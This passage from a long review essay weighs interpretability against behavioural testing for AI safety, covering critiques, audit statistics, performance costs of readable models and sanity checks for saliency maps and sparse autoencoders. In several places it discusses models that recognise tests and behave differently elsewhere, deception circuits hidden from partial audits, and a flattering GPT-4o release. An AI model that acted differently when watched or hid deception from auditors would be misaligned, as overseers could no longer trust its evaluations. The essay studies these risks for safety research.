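- The risks often lie in those unusual cases.

If all three are true, any description short enough to read will be least accurate in the cases where safety most depends on it. Hendrycks and Hiscott put the weights of an advanced model at terabytes and a readable explanation at under a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that explaining things makes learners search for general patterns and may lead them to overlook exceptions.

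This reasoning applies to a description that could replace the whole model, but a readout can be useful without being complete. A probe for cyberattack requests leaves out nearly everything the model computes, but developers can still measure how often it is right.

In stronger versions of the argument, the only way to learn what a complex system will do is to run it. Even if that is true, reading part of a system can establish a general fact about it, as the XOR network's formula did for inputs that nobody had run. In a large network, researchers would first have to find the relevant part.

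*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests dropping the requirement that people understand the description. It warns that human categories such as deception, planning and goals may not cover everything inside a capable model. It proposes that researchers identify stable internal structures, trace their effects and intervene on them before they know what the structures mean. This would avoid the compression problem, but a developer who can switch off an unnamed structure gains control over the computation without making it much more transparent.

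Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. Biologists haven't given up, and he thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious. A commenter with a neuroscience background disagreed in the discussion of Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In the commenter's experience, interpretability faces basically the same problems that hold back neuroscience, and easier access to every neuron doesn't remove them.

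Meteorologists measure temperature and pressure inside the atmosphere, so the comparison with the weather doesn't favour testing over inspection. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which they report using to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. The method involves looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthening or weakening those patterns, so it is a form of inspection, at a coarser level than circuits.

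Their argument remains a serious problem for attempts to show that a model will never deceive anyone, because such a proof must cover the rare cases that a short description omits. It is a much weaker objection to readouts that answer one question. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations may never catch up with the growth of models, but considers this less of a problem than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

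### A record of disappointments

The second half of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is historical. Over more than a decade, they write, one method after another caused excitement and then failed to hold up:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, seemed to show neurons that responded to single things such as whiskers. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, and images that nobody had hand-picked were often too strange to interpret.
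- Saliency maps failed a basic check of whether they depend on what the network has learned.
- One neuron in the language model BERT appeared to follow a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers used a different dataset.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
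- Sparse autoencoders disappointed the same company, which announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority.

They call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and conclude that the field should get fewer resources. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* expresses a similar frustration. Its author gave a talk on interpretability and struggled to answer a listener who asked what the point of it was. The author found the pictures pretty but had never seen anyone in industry use one of the best-known methods for making them.

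Potts considers this view of the record unfair. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisation method in 2013 to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, later helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. These examples mostly concern performance, and Potts concedes that the gains in safety seem to have come mainly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through further training and a new system prompt without identifying any circuit.

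He also observes that neural networks and other fields were mocked before they became important. This is a reason not to dismiss interpretability outright, but it is weak evidence that interpretability will succeed, because his examples leave out the mocked fields that never became important.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how reviewers judge interpretability research. They compare it with methods that avoid the extra work of dealing with a model's internals. This favours research that beats the baseline, which may not be the research that teaches us something about the model. The objection is fair for basic science, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose a safeguard now and needs the one that works best.

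There have also been successes since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. Google DeepMind has started using probes in Gemini, and swaps along Jacobian-lens directions have changed models' answers. Probing is the simplest of the methods, though, and neither success amounts to reverse-engineering a whole model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations, but the main question for this kind of safety research is still whether and how new techniques offer practical advantages over existing ones. The track record is therefore a reason to fund reverse-engineering cautiously. It can't show that the goal is impossible, because a new method could still succeed where several have failed.

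### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified both treatments. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

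The argument for treating AI the same way is that a good trial can establish that something works without showing why, and that explanations are less reliable than trials where knowledge of causes is patchy. Philosophers call the view that a system's proven reliability is enough to justify trusting it reliabilism. Engineering supports this view less well than medicine does. A structural engineer can calculate from known mechanics whether a bridge will carry a load, and people would rightly hesitate to cross a bridge whose designer could not.

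*Black Box Auditing Is Fine* (2024), a blog post replying to a paper critical of such audits, applies similar reasoning to algorithms that make decisions about people. It calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and tells auditors to test whether an algorithm is causing meaningful harm. It answers the complaint that such tests don't show how to repair a fault by arguing that repair is the engineer's job, and that an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. This is persuasive where harm is common enough to measure, as when a lender's algorithm rejects one group of applicants too often. It is less helpful for rare disasters that would be unacceptable even once.

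The mathematics of testing shows why rare failures are difficult. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million tests, that limit is about three in a million, so a model that then answers a billion requests could still fail about 3,000 times. This limit holds only if the tests resemble the requests the model will receive.

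A drug trial also relies on the drug being unable to recognise the trial, whereas some language models recognise tests. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of them and still behave differently elsewhere. Models may also have seen the test questions in training. Barez and colleagues add that a model that keeps learning after release may no longer be the one the testers examined, although that would also make an earlier inspection of its computation out of date.

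Even in medicine, a test can measure the wrong thing. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction matched the hospitals' records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. Using the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Critics of black boxes cite this as a reason to prefer models whose weights doctors can read and correct. Defenders reply that the hospital should test the model for the decision it will inform, and that a trial of sending patients home would expose the problem. Both remedies could work, but such a trial might harm patients.

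Grote takes a middle position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medical machine learning matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or to help doctors and machines make good decisions together. On this view, a narrow tool with a fixed use can earn trust from trials alone, particularly where mistakes do little harm or a doctor checks the result. Trials are a much weaker basis for trusting a general-purpose model that acts in situations nobody has tested and may be able to detect when it is being tested.

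### False confidence from a partial view

Inspection could make people less safe if they trust it too much. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. There could still be one in the other 70%. Inspecting the features that look most relevant doesn't solve the problem, because a feature with a harmless label can also contribute to deception.

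A calculation shows how much such an audit should reassure anyone. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains a deception circuit, and that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation. She examines 30% of it with a method that never misses a circuit it examines, and finds nothing. The chance that a circuit exists is now

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

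The audit has been of some use, but it does not show that the model is free of deception. Real methods also miss things in the parts they cover, so the true reduction would be smaller.

Careful work can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers studied networks, tiny compared with a language model, that had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023 to explain how the networks did this, another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both had left something out.

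In his essay, Nanda asks how anyone could rigorously prove that a model contains no deception circuit, and whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of it would be enough. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another doubted that this would be safe, because the exact strengths of features in a reconstruction might carry unwanted information, and many parts that make sense separately might do something unexpected together.

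But the same calculation applies to testing. If a set of tests that exposes a deceptive model 30% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive also falls from 10% to 7.2%. If inspection and testing both find nothing, and their misses are independent, the chance falls to about 5.2%. A partial view of the computation is therefore useful if the auditor knows how partial it is, especially if it fails in different cases from the tests. Barez and colleagues recommend that every audit state what share of the model it examined and with which tools, and that nobody treat it as sufficient evidence by itself.

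The danger also applies mostly to negative results. If an auditor finds a suspicious mechanism and confirms by intervention that it affects the output, the finding is just as important even if she hasn't examined most of the model. The argument therefore holds only as a warning against using inspection to certify that a model is safe.

### How to divide the effort

Few of these critics claim that every kind of inspection must fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott come close on reverse-engineering, advising that strategy should assume it will not succeed. But they would let some of that research continue, and their preferred alternative also works with activations. The blog post on auditing is more dismissive of explanations, though it is about what an auditor needs rather than what a developer could learn.

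The moderate claim has much wider support, including from people who work on interpretability. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely on large, diverse teams of people and AI systems to search for weaknesses through adversarial testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, partly to strengthen those tests and partly to prepare for when they begin to fail. He thinks they inevitably will as the stakes rise and models face more adversarial conditions.

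In the discussion of Nanda's essay, a researcher in AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to cause harm) objected to "unreasonable levels of emphasis" on interpretability. The researcher argued that finding a deceptive model is only one goal. A developer may also need to convince others that the model is deceptive, or to use it safely anyway, and reading activations doesn't obviously help much with either. Another commenter disagreed, suggesting that signs of bioengineering in the activations of a model writing a cake recipe could persuade people and serve as an alarm during use.

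Barez and colleagues also argue that money and staff spent on reverse-engineering are not available for safeguards that might reduce risk sooner, and that waiting for complete understanding before release would delay useful applications. They would spread investment across interpretability, testing, training methods, monitoring and governance, and would have funders estimate how much safety a large interpretability project adds compared with other uses of the money. They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, but leave open whether better training could eventually prevent the failures that now require it.

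## Does transparency cost performance?

The belief that interpretable models predict less accurately is older than modern deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and interpretability are in conflict. He gave a single decision tree, which a person can follow branch by branch, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

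In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart showing a trade-off between performance and explainability. Deep learning ranked highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data. Nobody had defined a unit of explainability, so nobody could have measured a method's position on the chart. She also thought the chart left out how analysts work. Someone who can understand a model may notice a mistake in the data, correct it, and end up with a more accurate model than the black box they started with.

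Breiman's paper also supports the other side. He observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and Rudin reasoned from this that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between interpretability and performance as contentious, partly because interpretability has no objective measure. They use a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand each variable in a table. This measures how well people understand the inputs, but a model can combine well-understood inputs in ways that nobody can follow.

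The debate also tends to treat four different costs as one:

- A developer who restricts a network's design may get a weaker model, or need more compute for an equally good one.
- A researcher who substitutes readable parts for the originals in a trained network loses whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce.
- Reading a network without changing it leaves its accuracy alone, but takes computing and human time.
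- Keeping a model's reasoning in written text may require longer outputs, or rule out more efficient ways of reasoning.

### Tables of meaningful variables

Rudin's argument is strongest for tabular data whose columns are already meaningful to people. Her four-line rule list for predicting arrests was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

More recent measurements show a small gap. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared black boxes with additive models, which have the form

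y = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Each f is a curve for one variable, so a person can plot all the curves and read off what every variable contributes. On tables with yes-or-no outcomes, the additive model had an average AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the black boxes and 0.883 for a linear model. This means the additive model wrongly ranks 10.0% of pairs of cases with different outcomes, and the black boxes 8.3%. The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box. The best one for each table would probably score higher, so the loss in AUC from requiring an additive model is likely to be somewhat larger than 0.017.

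Selbæk and Hammer also built predictors from explanations of the black boxes by adding up the effects each explanation assigned to the variables. The best of these scored 0.895, no better than the additive model fitted directly to the data. So a user who will only see an additive summary gains no readable information by starting from a black box, although the black box itself predicts a little better.

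What an additive model can't represent is an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on another. XOR is the simplest example. For any two curves,

[f1(0) + f2(0)] + [f1(1) + f2(1)] = [f1(0) + f2(1)] + [f1(1) + f2(0)]

XOR needs the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2, and the constants can't remove that difference because they are the same on both sides. Adding one term fixes the model, since x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives the right answer on all four inputs. But the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of variables, while a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million, not counting interactions among three or more.

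*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) explains why tables are the favourable case. Reordering a table's columns loses no information, so tables lack the spatial or sequential structure that deep networks exploit in pixels and words. Combinations of many decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tables.

Some tabular datasets are still hard for simple models. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares several methods on seven datasets using macro F1, which gives every class equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect predictions. XGBoost, the black box in the table below, sums the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

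| Dataset | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car evaluation | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The readable model performs almost as well as the opaque one on credit risk, but far worse on gestures. On forest cover, the decision tree's score may overstate how well a readable model can do, because a tree grown on several hundred thousand records can have too many branches for anyone to follow. Rudin's claim that the gap is often negligible therefore holds for many tabular datasets but not all, and a developer can easily check a particular one by fitting both kinds of model.

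### Converting lost performance into compute

For language models, the usual measure of performance is the loss, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. A 5% rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so researchers often estimate how much less training would have given the ordinary model the same loss.

As compute C grows, the loss typically follows a curve such as

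L = L_min + A · C^(−0.05)

L_min is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss. Suppose a readable model has 5% more reducible loss than an ordinary one. To raise the ordinary model's reducible loss by a factor of 1.05, its compute would have to fall by a factor of

1.05^(1/0.05) = 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

So a difference that looks minor would be equivalent to throwing away more than 60% of the training compute.

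The result depends heavily on the assumed scaling curve, so a published compute equivalent means little without that curve. With an exponent of −0.10 instead of −0.05, the same 5% corresponds to a factor of only 1.63. The factor also depends on whether the 5% refers to the reducible loss or the total. If the total rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and half of the original loss is irreducible, the reducible part has risen by 10%, which corresponds to a factor of 6.7 at an exponent of −0.05.

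### Concept layers in deep networks

Concept bottlenecks gave mixed results from the beginning. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified about 17.5% of the images, compared with about 20% for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained jointly and about 24% for models whose parts were trained separately. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

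On the bird task, the jointly trained model lost the least accuracy, but it was also the most exposed to leakage, which may account for some of the accuracy it kept. The small loss is less impressive if it came from making the model less readable.

Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, is the largest test of this approach. Guide Labs compares it with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. It says that all six used 2 to 16 times more compute and that Steerling comes within about 10% of their average. But in the same passage, Guide Labs says that Steerling beats the models with comparable budgets, which contradicts its claim that all six used more compute.

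Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The table applies this estimate to the model developers' published token counts. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute relative to Steerling | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1.35 trillion | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 1.3 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
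| DeepSeek 7B | 2 trillion | 1.3 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 2.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 6 trillion | 4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 11 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

By this estimate, three of the six used less than twice Steerling's compute. Steerling beats only Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and its lead over them comes entirely from GSM8K. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 after the main training run, about the same as theirs, and rose to 44.4 after another 150 billion tokens with much more mathematics and code. The lead therefore seems to come from the choice of data and has no clear connection with the concept layer.

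LLaDA is a closer comparison because it also generates text by filling in masked tokens. It used 1.7 times the compute and scored about ten points higher on average. This gap doesn't measure how much the concept layer lowers performance either, because the same training mistakes could have hurt a model without one. Guide Labs says its corpus had too little mathematics and code. It also says it masked too much of the text late in the main run, which lowered the model's scores on two benchmarks until extra training restored them. The other models' scores come from their developers' reports, and test conditions may have differed.

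Training the same network with and without the concept module better isolates the module's effect on performance. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) made this comparison in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, using the same data and testing three sizes of each of two kinds of language model. Average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same with and without the module throughout training. They call the difference a "fixed tax", meaning a modest, constant penalty at any given amount of compute.

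A constant percentage increase in loss can become expensive as training runs grow. If a concept module raises the loss by 2% at every scale, and the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.06, then matching the ordinary model takes 1.02^(1/0.06), or about 1.39, times as much compute at any scale. For a training run costing $100 million, that would add $39 million.

Guide Labs' later paper fits separate curves of loss against compute for models with and without a concept module. For models that predict the next token, the exponent of the total loss is −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. Taken literally, ten times more compute would lower the loss by 13% without the module and 15% with it, so the model with the module would eventually have the lower loss.

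Guide Labs doesn't claim this. It attributes the steeper curve to the smallest concept models, which start at a disadvantage because the fixed list of concepts takes up most of their parameters. The concept module accounts for about 89% of a network with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling. The curves also give the two versions different irreducible losses, 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. That is hard to believe, because the text should be about equally unpredictable for both. The small models evidently don't determine the curves well enough to show how the gap changes at larger scales.

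The largest ordinary model in these tests used about 10²⁰ operations, and Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 760 times as many. The curve for concept models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But if loss falls with compute at an exponent of −0.072, as it did for the smaller concept models, that error corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. Predictions for concept models also can't show what an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have achieved on the same data.

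The paper does contain one sign of a trade-off between transparency and performance. The finished model loses little performance when its residual channel, which carries whatever the concepts fail to capture, is removed. Training without the channel would have forced the entire prediction through concepts, making the readout complete. But in a smaller experiment, doing so reduced capability enough that Guide Labs kept the channel.

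### The weight-sparse frontier

Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly for networks with most weights set to zero. They trained models with 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 and 14.8 million nonzero weights and plotted each model's loss on ordinary code against the average size of its circuits for the 20 test tasks. Circuit size is only a stand-in for readability, but it provides a unit for the axis DARPA was missing.

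When the total number of parameters was held fixed, networks with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but a higher loss. So making a network of a given size more readable worsens its performance.

When the researchers enlarged the network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits shrank. One reason is that the location of a nonzero weight carries information. Picking one position out of 10 million takes about 23 bits, and picking one out of a billion takes about 30. A wider network also has fewer nonzero weights per neuron, so each neuron has fewer connections for a person to trace.

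However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than equally capable dense ones. Ordinary chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through them. The training procedure also keeps gradients for all the weights, including those it has set to zero, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The researchers think they can fix only part of this inefficiency.

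With the exponent of −0.05 from the earlier example, a hundredfold reduction in compute raises the reducible loss by about 26%, and a thousandfold reduction raises it by about 41%. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a much weaker model.

Gao and colleagues also report difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At the current penalty, the sparse version would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, more than outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. They suggest an option that would take less compute, a sparse model that covers only a narrow set of behaviours, such as refusal or deception, and connects to an existing dense model.

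Other ways of simplifying the connections may reduce performance less. Seet and colleagues cite work by Liu and others that penalised long connections between neurons during training. The networks became more modular and performed only slightly worse, but the tasks were small, so the results can't show how the drop in performance would grow in a language model.

### Substituting readable parts in a trained network

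Using a sparse autoencoder only to describe a network's activations does not reduce the network's performance, but performance drops when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces an activation and the rest of the network computes from it.

OpenAI researchers measured the effect on performance in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they passed one layer's activations through it, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. If reducible loss scales with compute to the power of −0.05, cutting compute tenfold raises that loss by only 12%, so a reconstruction can look accurate and still lose much of the benefit of the model's training compute.

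This was the effect of replacing a single layer. Replacing every MLP does more damage, as suggested by Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, which agrees with the original model on 50% of tokens. That figure doesn't convert directly into compute.

Retraining can remove much of the cost, at least in small networks. Elhadri and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each of their tables and then a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. They froze both and retrained only the output layer, so that it learned to work with the reconstructions. Because the autoencoder's decoder M and the output layer W are both linear, they could merge them:

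prediction scores = W · (M · f) = (W · M) · f

The final scores are a weighted sum of the features f. The new model's macro F1 was within 0.01 of the original network's on all seven datasets and slightly higher on five. XGBoost still beat the new model on six datasets, including forest cover, where it scored 0.942 to the new model's 0.878.

The readability of the replacement also matters. Elhadri and colleagues describe each feature with a short rule, such as an age limit combined with a limit on weekly working hours. Spam classification used an average of about three active features per decision, which a person could easily check, but forest cover classification used 115. The rules were also incomplete. One of the better ones covered 76% of the cases that strongly activated its feature, and another covered only 24%. The network kept its accuracy partly because its predictions use the features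 themselves, including the parts the rules leave out.

In these networks, only one layer came after the point of substitution, and the researchers could retrain it in full. A language model may have dozens of layers after that point, and retraining them would change the model the researcher wanted to understand.

### Reading a network without changing it

Probes, lenses and verbalisers don't change the model's forward pass, so they can't lower its accuracy. The amount of computation they add varies widely. A linear probe on a residual stream with 5,000 entries needs about 10,000 operations per token. A forward pass through a model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in five million.

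A natural language autoencoder takes far more compute to run. It generates up to 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript could require five million tokens.

The tools only need to be trained once. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B autoencoder takes 576 H100-hours, and a Gemma 2 transcoder was estimated to take 3,800. Guide Labs used about 161,000 hours on the A100, an older and slower chip, for Steerling's main training run. Building the tools for reverse-engineering a model of this size therefore takes a few percent of the compute needed to train one.

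Human time is harder to reduce. If reading one attribution graph takes three hours and a quarter of the attempts succeed, roughly in line with Anthropic's experience, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. At that rate, explaining 1,000 prompts would take roughly six person-years. A probe's readout takes no time to understand, but somebody has to collect the labelled examples and check that the probe still works when the inputs change.

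Reading a model's intermediate computations can also affect a service once someone acts on the readouts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and blocks them. A service that handles ten million requests a day would leave about 10,000 harmless ones unanswered, even though the model's benchmark scores stayed the same. Developers can block fewer harmless requests by sending flagged ones to a slower, more accurate check, which is one reason probes that use little compute work well with classifiers that use more.

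### Keeping the reasoning in words

A written chain of thought makes a model slower. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer, it generates 21 times as much text as it would by answering directly. Developers accept most of this slowdown to get better answers, so it shouldn't be attributed to transparency. The performance lost by keeping the reasoning readable is the difference between written reasoning and the best unreadable alternative.

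Guan and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and compute. A developer can often reach the same score with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model tends to be easier to monitor but may need more compute to produce its answers, which the researchers call a monitorability tax. Developers could make this tradeoff immediately because both models already exist, but the size of the tax depends on the models and the task.

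Latent reasoning is the main alternative to reasoning in written text, and its early results varied by task. Hao and colleagues tested their method, Coconut, on GPT-2.

| Task | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43% correct, 25 tokens | 34% correct, 8 tokens |
| Simple logic | 99% correct, 93 tokens | 100% correct, 9 tokens |
| Logic that requires planning | 78% correct, 49 tokens | 97% correct, 14 tokens |

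Written reasoning was longer than reasoning in vectors on both tasks. It was more accurate on school mathematics but much less accurate on the planning task, possibly because a vector can keep several options open while a written step commits the model to one. GPT-2 is far too small and old for us to infer much about current systems from these percentages, but they do show that written reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy on one kind of problem and improve it on another.

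The looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, reportedly matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. But they normally run their layers four times for each token, so the larger one does about as many operations as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Looping therefore mainly saves memory. A company that gave it up to keep its model's reasoning more readable would need a larger model, but not necessarily much more computation.

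Developers who avoid training the reasoning text directly also give up the chance to reward short or well-presented reasoning, which might make a model cheaper or more pleasant to use. How much they lose by this is unknown.

### What a fair comparison would require

Some of these estimates are more trustworthy than others. Anyone can check the results on tabular data by refitting the models. OpenAI's estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute is probably not exaggerated, because OpenAI developed the method and had reason to want a lower figure. Guide Labs' claim that concept layers reduce performance only slightly also comes from the developer, but it favours the company's product, and the company's experiments were at a far smaller scale than Steerling.

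To settle that claim, someone would have to train an ordinary model on the same tokens as Steerling, in the same order, with the same masking schedule and later training. An independent group could then run both models through the same benchmarks. Several smaller pairs would show whether the gap grows with model size, and the results should include the compute each readable model needs to match its ordinary counterpart. Guide Labs has already trained such pairs at small scales, so the main obstacle is the 161,000 GPU-hours that another full-size run would take.

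The comparison should also include several degrees of readability, for example with the residual channel at full strength, weakened and absent. Otherwise a developer could report a small loss in performance for a model that is only slightly easier to read. For latent reasoning, the equivalent test would compare two versions of one model with the same training and the same number of operations per answer, where only one version can reason in vectors. It would measure how often each version is right and how well a monitor can predict what each does.

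## Do the readouts show what the network uses, and how much of it?

A readout that is easy to produce is still no use if it misdescribes the computation. A series of experiments produced sensible-looking readouts from networks that had learned nothing, and from parts of a network that play no role in its answers. Before these experiments, researchers judged readouts largely by whether they looked sensible.

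### Readouts from untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the requirement that if a saliency map shows what matters to a classifier, a different classifier should give a different map. The most basic map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, the change in the class score S per unit change in each pixel. For the function w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so new weights always give a new map. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass.

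In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network couldn't have learned how the images relate to their true labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training.

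Maps that multiply the gradient by the input gave a more confusing result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, although the signs of the values stopped correlating with the original map almost immediately. The outline came from the input image. When a digit is on a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are.

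*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of a sanity check also depends on the images. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. A picture with a single object leaves little else to highlight, so guided backpropagation's original failure may partly reflect the choice of pictures. Passing such a check doesn't show that a map is correct, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

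Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it. It then had to use the description to judge whether words marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature.

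In the larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. This is probably because a random network still preserves information about which word it received. A feature that is active only on "court", for example, is easy to describe correctly but shows nothing about what the network learned in training.

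Another measure did separate the two. If p is each word's share of a feature's total activity, the entropy is

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

A feature active on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on eight words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in randomised models it tended to stay low. The experiment undermines the usual scores, but it doesn't show that SAE features of trained networks are meaningless. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs.

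### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs a dictionary of 3,200 features and set them to use about 20 per activation, matching the data.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions, and one of them came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version where some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.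 With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions can approximate the same activation, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right set.

They also trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version kept its dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values. A milder version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. The milder version almost matched a normal SAE on description scores (0.88 against 0.90) and on a test of editing single facts.

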